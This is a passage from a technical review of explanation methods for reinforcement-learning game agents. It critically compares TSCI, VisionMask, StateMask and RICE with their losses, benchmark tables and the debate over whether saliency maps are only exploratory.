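Since every weight lies between 0 and 1, rewarding deleted area is equivalent to penalising kept area. TSCI's loss is therefore close to SSINet's, but it uses a different distance, adds a term for expected reward and takes a discounted sum over time.

TSCI improves on SSINet by weighting the pixels of each frame in the stack separately, whereas SSINet applies a single mask to all the frames. In a driving game, TSCI's maps highlighted other cars most strongly in the two latest frames. That makes sense, because it takes at least two frames to work out a car's speed and direction.

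The training states come from recordings of the agent playing normally, so an explainer's mask at one step doesn't change which frame comes next. If the agent has no memory, each term in the sum over time depends only on its own state, so minimising the sum is the same as minimising the ordinary single-step loss, except that early steps in each recording count more. With $\gamma=0.99$, the 64th step counts about half as much as the first, and it isn't clear why an explanation of the first frame should matter more.

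The agents in the TSCI experiments have a memory called a GRU (gated recurrent unit), which carries information from one step to the next. If training passes the masked frames through this memory in order, a mask that hides something at one step can change the agent's actions several steps later, and the loss will reflect that change. This makes training on sequences useful, and it is why TSCI suits recurrent agents better than CXPlain, which treats every input separately.

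### A decoder attached to the agent's own features

The explainer is a U-Net, in which an encoder compresses the image and a decoder expands the result into a mask. Shi and colleagues use the agent's feature extractor as the encoder, freeze it, and train only the decoder. They expect this to reduce overfitting and to keep the masks consistent with the agent's internal representations. They trained on 640,000 states (10,000 recorded episodes of 64 steps each), about thirteen times as many as were used for SSINet.

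TSCI doesn't change the agent, but it needs a lot of access to it. Building the explainer requires a copy of the agent's first layers, and training it requires gradients through the whole agent. The extra term in the loss, which is optional, also uses the agent's estimates of future reward. Shi and colleagues point out that their definition of causality doesn't depend on how the agent produces its output. This is true, and one could test the definition with queries alone, but training the explainer takes much more access. Once trained, the explainer needs only the copied layers and its decoder.

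The paper's main text gives no timings for TSCI, only the claim that a trained model produces its interpretations "in little time". We can roughly estimate its break-even point against the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues, which needs about 256 runs of the agent per map. If one run of the explainer takes about as much computation as one run of the agent, and passing gradients back takes twice as much as a forward run, then training on each state takes as much as about six runs of the agent. One pass through the 640,000 training states therefore takes as much computation as 15,000 blurring maps, and thirty passes, the number used for SSINet, take as much as 450,000. With one map per decision, an agent that makes 15 decisions a second would reach 450,000 maps after a little over eight hours of play. A larger U-Net would raise both break-even figures.

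Each new agent also needs a new explainer, because the encoder is part of the agent.

### Learning to play from the selected pixels

In the main numerical test, Shi and colleagues trained new policies that could see only the pixels a given method had selected. Better play by these policies is supposed to indicate a better selection. The table gives average game scores over five training runs. The SSINet row comes from the 2020 paper, and the other rows come from the TSCI paper.

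| Pixels selected by | Enduro | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| TSCI | 2,903 | 2,517 |
| SSINet | 2,755 | 2,357 |
| SARFA | 2,369 | 2,085 |
| Blurring (Greydanus and colleagues) | 1,741 | 1,830 |
| Gradient | 819 | 836 |

TSCI scores 23% and 21% higher than SARFA, the best of the per-input methods, but only 5% and 7% higher than SSINet. Neither paper's table gives the spread between training runs, so it is hard to know whether the causal definition helped at all. The figures for blurring and gradients are the same in both papers, apart from rounding. The later paper probably reused the earlier results, which makes small differences even less informative.

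A bigger problem is that the test evaluates new agents instead of the original one. It shows that the selected pixels contain enough information to learn the game, which could be true even if the original agent relied on something else. For example, if an agent plays Enduro by watching a quirk of the scenery, a faithful explainer would select the scenery. A new agent trained on those pixels might do badly, while an unfaithful explainer that outlined all the cars would score well.

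The new policies train on masked inputs, so they could also learn from the shape of the mask. The jointly trained predictors of L2X and INVASE have the same weakness. Blurring and SARFA don't train a network to make their masks, though their maps also depend on the agent's decision.

A second experiment, which stays closer to the original agent, compares TSCI's objective with two alternatives in the same network. For the first, the "CXPlain objective", Shi and colleagues apply the triangle-inequality step to a single-step version of Granger causality, which gives essentially TSCI's loss without the sum over time. The name is misleading because, unlike Schwab and Karlen's method, this one does not learn from stored scores. The second, the imitation objective, treats the agent's action as the correct answer in a classification problem and maximises its log-probability. Both alternatives train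 on separate states instead of whole episodes.

Shi and colleagues then had the agent play twice from the same starting point, once with full frames and once with only the selected features, and compared the two runs. None of the three objectives reduced the agent's return. TSCI did better on the finer measures, which compare the action probabilities and expected rewards in the two runs step by step. It also had a lower "temporal causality error", which is the undiscounted form of the term in its own training loss that measures changes in behaviour. The results are averages over seven games.

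Because the returns are equal, a user who cared only about whether the masked agent still plays well would have no reason to prefer TSCI. Its lower matching errors are an advantage, because an explanation of this agent should preserve its behaviour as well as its score. Still, the last measure favours TSCI, and the cause of the improvement is unclear. If the agent had no memory, the single-step objective would target the undiscounted error more directly than TSCI's discounted loss does. The advantage may therefore come from training through the agent's memory, or from some other difference between training on episodes and on separate states.

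As with SSINet, the agent's average return was at least as high with TSCI's masks as with full frames, and Shi and colleagues again take this as a success. Any real improvement would mean that the discarded pixels had been affecting play.

### Masking one frame at a time

Shi and colleagues also intervened directly on the agent's input. They masked parts of individual frames in the stack of four, where frame 4 is the newest, and measured the game score without changing the agent's weights.

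| Frames partly masked | Effect on score |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 3 alone | little |
| 4 | clear drop |
| 3 and 4 | larger drop |
| 1, 2 and 3 | drop, but no collapse |
| 2, 3 and 4, or all four | near collapse |

They conclude that the agent depends most on the newest frame and also on the connections between frames. This experiment doesn't need an explainer, and it is probably the paper's best evidence about what the agent uses, because it measures the effect of a change.

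Masking frame 4 throughout a game only delays the agent's view of the hidden region by one step. Each frame moves back one place in the stack at every step, so the same image appears unmasked as frame 3 one step later. Masking frames 3 and 4 delays the information by two steps. Part of the drop attributed to the importance of the newest frame may therefore just be the effect of slower reactions.

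The masked patches are also unlike anything the agent saw in training. Shi and colleagues argue that losing background does no harm, because the agent plays well with TSCI's masks, which black out most of it. But TSCI was trained to produce masks that leave the agent's behaviour unchanged, so this result may not hold for the patches, which were not chosen that way.

The first row of the table matters because TSCI's maps for a driving game mark the cars in both of the last two frames as causes. If masking frame 3 alone makes little difference, the agent can presumably get the same information from the other frames. Each of the earlier frames is then redundant, like the car when there is also a red light. The score is a coarse measure and could miss small changes in the agent's actions. Even so, a map in such a case can highlight a feature that is sufficient but makes no difference by itself.

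To explain the drops in score, Shi and colleagues trained a separate TSCI model for each masking scheme. When frame 3 or frame 4 was masked, the new maps put more weight on earlier frames, which the paper describes as the agent shifting its attention. The agent may well have relied more on those frames, but the maps for different schemes come from different explainers, so some of the change could be random variation in training. Yang and colleagues' review explainers, for example, disagreed when only the random seed changed. Training several explainers for each scheme would show how much of the shift comes from this variation.

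The retraining also shows how narrowly one can reuse a trained explainer. Shi and colleagues retrained the explainer when they blanked out part of the input, even though the agent and the game stayed the same. A per-input method can explain an altered frame without any training. For an experimenter who wants to try many small changes, retraining removes much of the benefit of a fast explainer.

In a similar comparison of agents with different memories, Shi and colleagues trained new recurrent agents that received one, two, three or four frames at a time. The single-frame agent did badly, and more frames helped, even though the GRU could in principle have remembered the earlier ones. In the single-frame agent's map, green background in the current frame outweighed the lane lines in previous frames, which Shi and colleagues take as a sign that the GRU had failed to connect them. The scores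 support the advice to stack frames, but the explanation for why it helps rests on the maps. Shi and colleagues leave the possible reasons for the GRU's weakness to be verified in future work.

### Are saliency maps only exploratory?

Researchers had already criticized inferences of this kind. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that relied on saliency maps. In 40 of these, the researchers used the map to infer how the agent worked. Only three of the claims came with additional or more direct experimental evidence.

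Atrey and colleagues then tested three such inferences. They used ToyBox, a version of several Atari games that lets researchers edit the game's state. They could move a wall or an enemy and let the game draw a normal frame, which avoids the half-erased images that masking produces. They made maps with three per-input methods, one based on gradients, one on blurring and one on hiding whole objects.

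The first inference was that agents playing Breakout learn to aim at tunnels. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and good agents open a tunnel through the wall and send the ball behind it. The inference is popular because saliency maps highlight the area around the tunnel. If it is correct, the tunnel should remain salient when the whole wall moves sideways. But the tunnel's saliency weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original pattern.

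In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. One hypothesis was that the agent used the score to track where it was in a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues intermittently reset the displayed score, randomised it, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, but the score's saliency followed nearly the same pattern over time in each case. The correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency were between 0.04 and 0.27, and only one was statistically significant.

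Tests did not support the third inference, drawn from watching Amidar, that nearby enemies are more salient than distant ones. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relationship between distance and saliency, and moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect on their saliency.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for forming hypotheses about an agent but can't confirm them. They recommend making each hypothesis falsifiable by naming the salient concept, what the agent has supposedly learned about it, and the behaviour that should result.

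In the TSCI paper, Shi and colleagues call this conclusion contentious. They object that Atrey and colleagues' method doesn't work for recurrent agents, and that it tests whether maps agree with human inspection, whereas a map is meant to find the regions the model relies on.

The first objection is partly right. Atrey and colleagues tested only agents without memory, and they acknowledge that repeated interventions would not work well on agents that remember earlier interventions. They expect other aspects of the approach to carry over, and a researcher could make just one change per game before restarting. More importantly, the difficulty of applying the test to recurrent agents is not evidence that maps of those agents would pass it.

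The second objection is stronger, at least for Breakout. The agent may have responded only to gaps on one side of the wall, without learning a general concept of a tunnel. A faithful map would then change when the wall moved, as the maps did. The experiment refutes the claim that the agent aims at tunnels, but the map could still be accurate. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* also distinguishes agreement with human reasoning from fidelity to the agent's reasoning.

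But Atrey and colleagues acknowledge that the agent's concepts may differ from human ones, and they write that their method is meant to expose such mismatches. They criticize the step from a map to a statement such as "the agent aims at tunnels", which fails even if the map is perfect. The objection also doesn't apply to the Amidar score experiment, because it compares saliency with the agent's own performance. The maps correctly marked the score as important, since changing it made the agent play worse, but they didn't show how it mattered or which changes would do the most damage.

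The objection also applies to Shi and colleagues' earlier work. To evaluate SSINet in Duckietown, they marked the right edge line and the centre line by hand as the "true" features, partly because human drivers use them. They then measured how much of these lines each mask kept and how much background it removed. The product of the two measures had a squared correlation of 0.50 to 0.76 with the masked car's score on four maps, so it predicts good driving, but it doesn't test whether the original agent used the lines.

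The reply rebuts the charge that the maps are wrong, but it doesn't justify the explanations that people build on them. TSCI's experiments don't justify those explanations either. Shi and colleagues say that masking frames changes the meaning of the input, unlike earlier pixel-level manipulations, but masking changes only the pixels, not the game's state. A stronger test would move a car in the game, then check whether the mask follows it and whether the agent's action changes as the map implies.

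Such a test needs one more precaution with a trained explainer, because an edited game state may be unlike the recordings the explainer learned from. A strange mask could then be the explainer's error instead of a fact about the agent. A quick check is to feed the masked frame back to the agent and see whether it repeats its action. If it doesn't, the explainer has failed at the one thing it was trained to do, which is to preserve the action. If the agent does repeat its action, the mask is sufficient to produce it, but the mask may still omit a redundant cause, or the unfamiliar black surroundings may have influenced the action.

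Some researchers have responded to Atrey and colleagues by no longer trying to explain finished agents. In *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) object that maps made after training have no basis in how the agent learned. They also object that saliency maps ignore the record of the agent's interaction with its environment, but this applies less to TSCI, which learns from recorded play. They instead train the agent and its explanations together, with a separate mask for each source of reward. In the game Gopher, for example, hitting the gopher and filling holes bring separate rewards. Each mask should keep everything needed to predict its own reward and as little else as possible, and what it keeps should be of little use for predicting the other rewards.

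This makes the masks part of the agent's decision process, but it produces a new agent and can't explain an existing one. It also relies on knowing in advance which features shouldn't matter. Lu and colleagues suggest treating the displayed score in Atari games as non-causal, and they train the agent's encoder to ignore such features. A designer can reasonably impose that assumption on a new agent, but it would have been false for the Amidar agent that Atrey and colleagues tested, and they found this out only by changing the score.

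## VisionMask: a separate mask for each action

TSCI's mask shows what is enough to produce the action an agent took. But someone watching a driving agent may want to know why it braked when it could have changed lanes. VisionMask, the explainer introduced in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, outputs a separate mask for every available action. Zuo and colleagues also scored it on held-out frames from six environments, which is unusual. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that researchers typically make saliency maps for a few moments of one agent's play and judge them by eye.

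### From classes to actions

VisionMask adapts an explainer for image classifiers. In *What You See is What You Classify*, Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022) trained a network called the Explainer to output one mask per class in a single pass. Training merges the masks of all classes present in the image. The frozen classifier should still recognise those classes in the merged region and be as undecided as possible about the rest. Other loss terms keep the masks small and smooth. Only these terms shape the masks of absent classes, which therefore tend to be nearly empty.

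To check that the masks differed by class, Stalder and colleagues applied the wrong class's mask to pictures. On pictures containing cats, the classifier gave "cat" an average probability of 73% without a mask, 61% with the cat mask and 6% with the dog mask. When they trained the same network with Dabkowski and Gal's loss, "cat" still got 59% with the dog mask, so that mask was barely specific to dogs.

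Zuo and colleagues argue that explanations should treat the actions an agent rejects differently from the classes a classifier rejects. A good classifier gives absent classes a probability near zero, but an agent's second choice may be almost as probable as its first, and one frame can contain reasons for several actions.

### The loss

For a frame $s$ and each of the $K$ actions, VisionMask outputs a mask $m_i$. The masked frame $s_i$ keeps the selected region and replaces everything else with a filler $r$, normally the game's background. Its complement $\tilde s_i$ does the reverse:

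$$s_i=m_i\odot s+(1-m_i)\odot r,\qquad \tilde s_i=(1-m_i)\odot s+m_i\odot r .$$

The frozen agent processes all $2K$ pictures. Write $z_{ij}$ for its logit for action $j$ on the masked frame $s_i$, and $a$ for the action it chose on the full frame. Two terms create the contrast between actions:

$$L_{\text{pos}}=-\frac1K\log\frac{e^{z_{aa}}}{\sum_j e^{z_{aj}}},\qquad L_{\text{neg}}=-\frac1K\log\frac{e^{z_{aa}}}{\sum_i e^{z_{ia}}} .$$

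$L_{\text{pos}}$ is small when the agent prefers $a$ to the other actions on the region selected for $a$. $L_{\text{neg}}$ is small when that region supports $a$ more strongly than the regions selected for other actions do.

Suppose an agent can only brake or accelerate, and it brakes for a car ahead. The braking mask shows the car, and on that region the agent's logits are 3 for braking and 0 for accelerating. The fraction in $L_{\text{pos}}$ is then $e^3/(e^3+1)\approx0.95$. If the accelerating mask also shows the car, the braking logit is 3 in both masked images and the fraction in $L_{\text{neg}}$ is only 0.5. If it shows only open road and the braking logit drops to 0, the fraction rises to 0.95.

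Comparing logits across pictures is questionable for the agents in Super Mario Bros and the three Atari games. Adding 5 to every logit for one picture changes $L_{\text{neg}}$ but not the action probabilities, so a mask can lower this term without changing the policy's output. The comparison makes more sense for the agents in VizDoom and Highway, whose outputs are estimates of future reward.

The other two terms concern the complement and the size of the masks. With $\tilde p_{ij}$ for the probability of action $j$ on $\tilde s_i$, and $\bar m_i$ for the average weight in mask $i$,

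$$L_{\text{ne}}=\frac1{K^2}\sum_{i,j}\tilde p_{ij}\log\tilde p_{ij},\qquad L_{\text{area}}=\frac1K\sum_i\big|\bar m_i-a_{\max}\big| .$$

$L_{\text{ne}}$ is lowest when the agent gives every action the same probability on the unselected region. Like the fourth term of Dabkowski and Gal's loss, it favours a mask that contains both a car and a red light when both are present and either would make the agent brake.

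However, an agent that sees an empty road drives on rather than becoming undecided. Removing every reason to brake therefore doesn't satisfy $L_{\text{ne}}$. Dabkowski and Gal's version, which only requires the chosen class to become improbable, would suit agents better. In practice, $L_{\text{ne}}$ did very little on Super Mario Bros., where adding it to the two contrastive terms changed the insertion score (explained below) from 56.7 to 56.5.

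The absolute value in the formula penalises a mask for being too small as well as too large, which makes $a_{\max}$ a target. Zuo and colleagues instead describe it as an upper limit with no minimum, so that the mask for a rejected action can be empty. They tried values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. The insertion score stayed at about 57, while the maps became much more spread out. The size of the highlighted area therefore depends partly on the designer's setting, and a user shouldn't read a large area as a sign that the agent was considering many things.

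### Does it answer "why not that action?"

The masks for rejected actions get a weaker training signal than the mask for the chosen one. On a frame where the agent braked, the loss doesn't require the agent to prefer accelerating when it sees the region selected for accelerating. Zuo and colleagues left this requirement out because their main aim was to explain the chosen action. Training on that frame mainly teaches the explainer to keep the accelerating mask off whatever supports braking. The explainer learns what supports accelerating from frames where the agent did accelerate, and has to generalise from those.

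Two terms of the loss also conflict. If the accelerating mask includes the car, the agent sees a reason to brake and $L_{\text{neg}}$ goes up. If the mask leaves the car out, the agent sees it in the complement and brakes decisively, so $L_{\text{ne}}$ goes up. The network can only compromise, perhaps by dimming the car.

A direct test would measure how often the agent chooses each action when it sees only the region selected for that action, much as Stalder and colleagues did for cats and dogs. Zuo and colleagues report scores only for the chosen action. The contrast shapes the training, but they give no evidence that the mask for a rejected action shows what favoured that action.

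### Access and cost

Like TSCI, VisionMask trains by passing gradients through the frozen agent, but it doesn't copy any of the agent's layers. Once trained, it produces all its masks from the observation alone, and the action only determines which mask to read. Zuo and colleagues call the method model-agnostic because it works with any agent that chooses actions from images, though each trained explainer explains only the agent it was trained with.

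VisionMask is also fairly quick to train. The Super Mario Bros dataset has 9,692 frames, and ten passes through the 80% used for training took 0.68 hours. An appendix to *Why the Agent Made that Decision* lists 50 passes for this game, which would take about 3.4 hours. VisionMask then explained the 970 test frames in 10 seconds, compared with 52 minutes for RISE and almost 26 hours for LIME. On these figures, VisionMask takes less total time than RISE, including training, after about 3,800 frames, and less than LIME after about 130. At 15 decisions a second, 3,800 frames is a little over four minutes of play. The appendix has no timings for SARFA or the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues.

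### Does the masked frame preserve the action?

For their simplest measure, Zuo and colleagues overlay the map on the frame and count how often the agent still chooses its original action. The table gives the percentages on held-out frames.

| Method | Mario | Enduro | Seaquest | Ms. Pac-Man | VizDoom | Highway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisionMask | 95.9 | 98.7 | 99.6 | 98.7 | 87.8 | 98.1 |
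| Explainer | 92.2 | 90.2 | 95.3 | 97.6 | 84.2 | 95.0 |
| RISE | 80.5 | 90.3 | 92.0 | 92.6 | 83.8 | 82.5 |
| LIME | 78.7 | 88.1 | 90.1 | 84.5 | 72.1 | 77.8 |
| SARFA | 16.9 | 27.9 | 44.8 | 42.4 | 76.1 | 97.6 |
| Blurring | 16.9 | 27.4 | 44.6 | 46.1 | 75.2 | 92.7 |

The Mario agent has seven actions, so guessing at random would preserve the action about 14% of the time. SARFA and blurring do barely better than that.

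This test is unfair to SARFA and blurring, however. VisionMask's $L_{\text{pos}}$ trains it to make the agent choose the same action on the masked frame, which is what the test measures, and the Explainer is trained for much the same thing. SARFA and blurring only score the importance of each pixel, and their scores are not designed to be used as transparency levels. Doubling all the scores would keep the pixels in the same order of importance, but it would change the overlaid frame and might well change the agent's action.

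A map that keeps the whole frame would also score 100%. RISE nearly does this on Mario, where its maps are almost uniform, with a sparseness of 2.0 compared with 82.3 for VisionMask. RISE's 80.5% therefore mostly shows that the agent can handle a slightly faded frame.

### Insertion and deletion

Two further measures, insertion and deletion, use only the ranking of the pixels. They work like the Inclusion and Exclusion AUC in the FastSHAP tests, but they restore or remove single pixels and track the probability of the agent's original action. Both scores are percentages, and a good ranking gives high insertion and low deletion.

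| Environment | Insertion, VisionMask | Insertion, best other | Deletion, VisionMask | Deletion, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario | 67.6 | 49.0 (Explainer) | 20.4 | 18.9 (RISE) |
| Enduro | 41.2 | 39.1 (RISE) | 32.9 | 33.3 (SARFA) |
| Seaquest | 34.3 | 30.0 (Explainer) | 6.4 | 7.6 (SARFA) |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 62.8 | 59.2 (Explainer) | 17.0 | 18.8 (SARFA) |
| VizDoom | 18.1 | 17.6 (Explainer) | 14.2 | 14.4 (Explainer) |
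| Highway | 25.8 | 25.6 (SARFA) | 19.8 | 20.0 (LIME, RISE) |

VisionMask wins eleven of the twelve comparisons and loses to RISE on deletion in Mario. It leads by 18.6 points on insertion in Mario, but by at most 4.3 points in its other ten wins. On VizDoom and Highway its leads are at most half a point, and the paper's table gives no spread between training runs, so these wins are weak evidence that VisionMask is better there. SARFA is second on deletion in all three Atari games, so it ranked the pixels well there, even though overlaying its maps as masks preserved the action less than half the time.

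These measures still favour VisionMask somewhat, because they fill removed pixels with the same background used in its training. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* uses insertion but not deletion, on the grounds that deletion is too similar to how perturbation methods make their maps. For VisionMask, the same worry applies to insertion, since it is trained by showing the agent parts of a frame on a plain background.

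### What fills the hidden region

Zuo and colleagues trained VisionMask on Mario with four different fillers. Sparseness measures how concentrated the map is, and higher values mean more concentrated.

| Filler | Insertion | Deletion | Sparseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 67.5 | 20.4 | 62.3 |
| Blur | 56.9 | 25.0 | 56.6 |
| Average colour | 54.5 | 18.2 | 45.5 |
| Black | 51.7 | 16.8 | 28.5 |

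(The sparseness with the background filler is 62.3 here but 82.3 in the main results. The paper doesn't explain the difference.)

If each test used the same filler as training, as the paper's pseudocode suggests, then the insertion and deletion scores in different rows come from different tests and are not strictly comparable. Sparseness is comparable because it depends only on the map. It falls by more than half when the filler is black instead of background. The agent and the game are the same, so the explanation itself depends on what fills the hidden region.

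The filler may also account for much of VisionMask's lead over the Explainer. Stalder and colleagues' version fills hidden pixels with black. If Zuo and colleagues kept that filler, they trained the Explainer with black but tested it with background. Its insertion score on Mario was 49.0, close to the 51.7 that VisionMask gets with black. The deletion scores fit this explanation less well, since VisionMask with black scores 16.8 and the Explainer 23.6. Zuo and colleagues credit the improvement to the contrast between actions, but they never tested VisionMask without that contrast. They did test it with the Explainer's area term, which lowered the insertion score by only about three points.

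No filler is neutral. Stalder and colleagues mention that a classifier gives fairly high scores to all classes when given a completely black image. Zuo and colleagues chose the background partly because black and blur did not give "clear and reasonable" masks for the game agents, according to the appendix of *Why the Agent Made that Decision*. The insertion score is better evidence for their choice than how reasonable the masks look.

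The background used as filler can also carry information for the agent. In Enduro, replacing a car with road shows the agent a road without that car, which it has seen many times. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the filler combines empty sea with the background of the oxygen gauge, so hiding the gauge may look to the agent like an empty tank, which is an urgent reason to surface. A mask could then include the gauge only to keep the agent from reacting to an oxygen shortage that isn't real.

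### Removing objects

The paper's best evidence about what the agents respond to comes from simpler experiments, in which Zuo and colleagues erased an object that VisionMask had highlighted and ran the agent again. In one frame, Mario moves left, away from a piranha plant, but jumps right when the plant is erased. In Enduro, the agent holds its speed behind another car and accelerates when the car is gone. In Seaquest, it fires at a shark and stops when the shark is gone.

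These are interventions on the agent's input, and each one shows that the object affected the agent's action in that frame. They also explain better than the masks do why the agent chose one action over another. The car in front kept the Enduro agent from accelerating, and we know this because the agent accelerated when the car was removed.

Erasing an object changes the picture but not the state of the game. Atrey and colleagues call this kind of change a distortion. It is milder than masking most of the frame, since the result can look like a frame the game might have drawn. But it doesn't show how the agent would keep playing if the game didn't contain that object.

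In another Mario frame, the agent makes an accelerated jump to the right when facing a Goomba (a small walking enemy) and two pipes. Erasing either the Goomba or the top of the second pipe changes this to a jump on the spot. The action depended on both, like the agent that brakes only when there is a car and a red light.

Two of the Seaquest examples are hard to reconcile. In one, the submarine is about to dive with a full tank, and erasing half of the oxygen bar keeps it at the surface, as expected. In the other, it is waiting at the surface to refill, and erasing the right-hand end of the bar makes it set off, even though less oxygen should be a reason to keep waiting. Either the agent doesn't use the bar the way a person would, or the edited bar is unlike anything it has encountered before. Both maps correctly marked the bar as important, but neither showed how the agent was using it.

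Zuo and colleagues present these cases as illustrations and don't say how often erasing a highlighted object leaves the action unchanged. They also describe only one clear control, in which erasing the ground behind Mario made no difference. Erasing highlighted and unhighlighted objects of similar size in a few hundred random frames would show how much better the map is than guessing at finding objects that affect the action. The test would take little computation because the frozen agent would process each edited frame only once.

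### Sixty-three viewers

Zuo and colleagues also showed 63 people nine decisions from Mario, Enduro and Seaquest, each with VisionMask's map. Over 89% of participants found the maps helpful for understanding the agent's decisions. The yes-or-no questions covered whether the map matched the participant's own understanding and whether it seemed reasonable.

This measures how convincing the maps are. A map that highlights the shark will match most people's understanding of why a submarine fires, even if the agent fires whenever its oxygen is low. The study had no comparison group and no maps from other methods, so we can't tell whether a map made by blurring, or a hand-drawn circle around the nearest enemy, would have done as well. Participants also didn't have to predict what the agent would do next. Zuo and colleagues say that the maps help users calibrate their trust in the agent, but testing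 this would require showing people some decisions where the agent relied on the wrong thing and checking whether their trust went down. Greydanus and colleagues came closer to this test in 2017 by asking students to judge agents that the researchers had deliberately trained to rely on hint pixels.

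## StateMask and FEX: training from outputs alone

Training TSCI or VisionMask requires gradients through the agent, so neither can be trained when the agent's owner lets outsiders run it but not see its internals. An explainer trained by reinforcement learning can work without that access. It tries actions at random and learns to repeat those that score well, and the score can come from a program whose internals are hidden. StateMask changes an agent's actions to find the moments that decided a game, while FEX hides parts of a classifier's input to find those that decided a prediction.

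### Which moments decided the game?

In Pong, just after an agent hits the ball, it can move its paddle anywhere for a while without affecting the game. When the ball comes back, a wrong move loses the point. A saliency map may highlight the ball in both situations and miss this difference. *StateMask* (Cheng, Wu et al., 2023) trained a network to identify when the agent's moves matter.

At each step, their mask network sees the state and makes a binary choice. It either leaves the agent's action alone or replaces it with a different action drawn at random. Write $\pi$ for the frozen agent, $\pi_\theta$ for the same agent with some of its actions replaced, and $\eta$ for the expected total reward. Training solves

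$$\min_\theta\ \big|\eta(\pi_\theta)-\eta(\pi)\big|\quad\text{with at least a share } c \text{ of actions replaced.}$$

The condition prevents the network from closing the gap by never replacing an action, so the network has to find moments where a random action does no harm. A state's importance is the probability that the network keeps the agent's own action there.

The absolute value makes training awkward. One could push the masked agent's reward up when it is too low and down when it is too high, but training might then swing back and forth around the target. Cheng and colleagues instead look for steps that cannot widen the gap. If $\eta_{\text{old}}$ and $\eta_{\text{new}}$ are the masked agent's rewards before and after a training step, the step is safe when

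$$\eta_{\text{old}}\ \le\ \eta_{\text{new}}\ \le\ 2\eta(\pi)-\eta_{\text{old}} .$$

If the agent wins 60% of its games and the masked agent wins 50%, any new result from 50% to 70% is at least as close to the agent's as before. The value of $\eta_{\text{new}}$ is unknown in advance, but a bound from earlier work on reinforcement learning limits how far it can differ from an estimate based on games already played. The limit depends on how much the mask network changes in one step. Under the theorem, a step is safe if both ends of the interval this allows are within the range.

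The theorem gives no guarantee if the masked agent already wins more often than the original, because the safe range is then empty. The proof also doesn't cover two substitutions in the working algorithm, which replaces the largest change at any state with an average, and then replaces that average with the clipping rule of PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can move a policy. The gap still shrank steadily during training in all ten games, but a small gap doesn't guarantee that the network has found the right moments.

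### Testing the marked moments

After training, the masked agent's reward differed from the original's by 5.17% on average, with a range from zero in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole, to 14.98% in the card game DouDizhu. These figures mean little without the share of actions replaced, since a network that never masked an action would show no difference in reward. In five of the ten games, Cheng and colleagues set the weight of the term that encourages masking to zero. The ranking of moments in those games can still be informative, because training makes masking rarer where it lowers the reward. But where masking doesn't lower the reward, training leaves its probability at its starting value, so the raw importance scores partly depend on the network's initialization.

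The fidelity test is more direct. It takes the most important 10% to 40% of the steps in a recorded game and finds the longest unbroken run among them. It then replays the game up to that run, substitutes random actions for its duration, and lets the agent finish. If the reward changes by $d$, out of a possible $d_{\max}$, and the run covers $l$ of the game's $L$ steps, the score is

$$\log\frac{|d|}{d_{\max}}-\log\frac{l}{L}.$$

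StateMask had the highest score in every game, measured across 500 recorded games for each agent. Two of its three competitors rank moments by the agent's estimates of future reward, which someone with only query access wouldn't have. The third, EDGE, fits a statistical model to recorded games.

The test favours StateMask because it makes the same change that StateMask trained on. The score also depends on how a method's top steps cluster, so two methods can be tested on runs of quite different lengths in the same game. A run covering 5% of the game that changes the reward by half the maximum scores 2.3, while one covering 20% with the same effect scores 0.9.

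In a user study, 41 people watched videos of a penalty shoot-out and chose the explanation that best matched their intuition. With a strong agent, 71% chose StateMask's explanation, and with a weaker one, 59% did. But an explanation that matches intuition isn't obviously better. In one StarCraft II game, StateMask marks the opening moves as critical and the final assault as unimportant, even though the assault is the most dramatic part of the game. By then the enemy's army is gone and the agent's units attack automatically, so the agent doesn't need to make any decisions. StateMask also gives hopeless positions low importance, because no action can rescue them.

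### Causes that cancel out

Suppose an agent has two chances to score and needs only one goal. It would score both times, while a random shot would miss. Randomising either chance doesn't change the result, but randomising both loses the game. To replace as many actions as possible, the network randomises one chance and leaves the other, so a viewer sees only one of the two decisive moments. The same problem arises with masks that select a small sufficient set for the agent that brakes for a car or a red light.

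Cheng and colleagues mention another weakness, which is that good and bad moments in one game can offset each other. The same can happen across games, because the objective compares only averages. For example, an agent might reach position A in half its games and position B in the other half. At A it blunders and wins 20% of the time, though a random move would win 50% of the time. At B it plays well and wins 80% of the time, compared with 50% for a random move.

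| Actions replaced at | Games won |
|---|---|
| neither position | 50% |
| A only | 65% |
| B only | 35% |
| both positions | 50% |

Masking both positions leaves the average at exactly 50%. This fully satisfies the objective with the largest possible mask, so neither position counts as important, even though the agent's choice at each one changes its chances by 30 points.

### RICE: ordinary PPO with a bonus

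Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024) simplified the mask network's training in *RICE*. They mainly aimed to improve weak agents by restarting training from critical moments, which produces a new agent, but their mask network explains the original one.

The simplification rests on an assumption about random actions. Let $A(s,a)$ be the advantage of action $a$ in state $s$, meaning how much more reward it brings than the agent's usual behaviour. Assume that a random action has no positive advantage on average in any state. With $\mu(s)$ for the probability of masking and $\gamma$ for the discount factor, a standard identity gives

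$$\eta(\pi_\theta)-\eta(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\mu(s)\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{random}}A(s,a)\Big]\ \le\ 0,$$

where the states $s$ are those that the masked agent visits. Masking can then only lower the reward. To close the gap it is enough to maximise the masked agent's reward, with no absolute value and no special algorithm. The mask network trains with ordinary PPO and gets a small bonus $\alpha$ each time it replaces an action.

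Cheng and colleagues report that this cut training time by an average of 16.8% over eight tasks, though the timings in their table give an average of about 17.1%. The reductions ranged from 12% to 19%. For a simulated self-driving car, training took 24.7 hours instead of 30.5. Fidelity scores were similar to StateMask's, and changing the bonus by a factor of a hundred had little effect on the scores.

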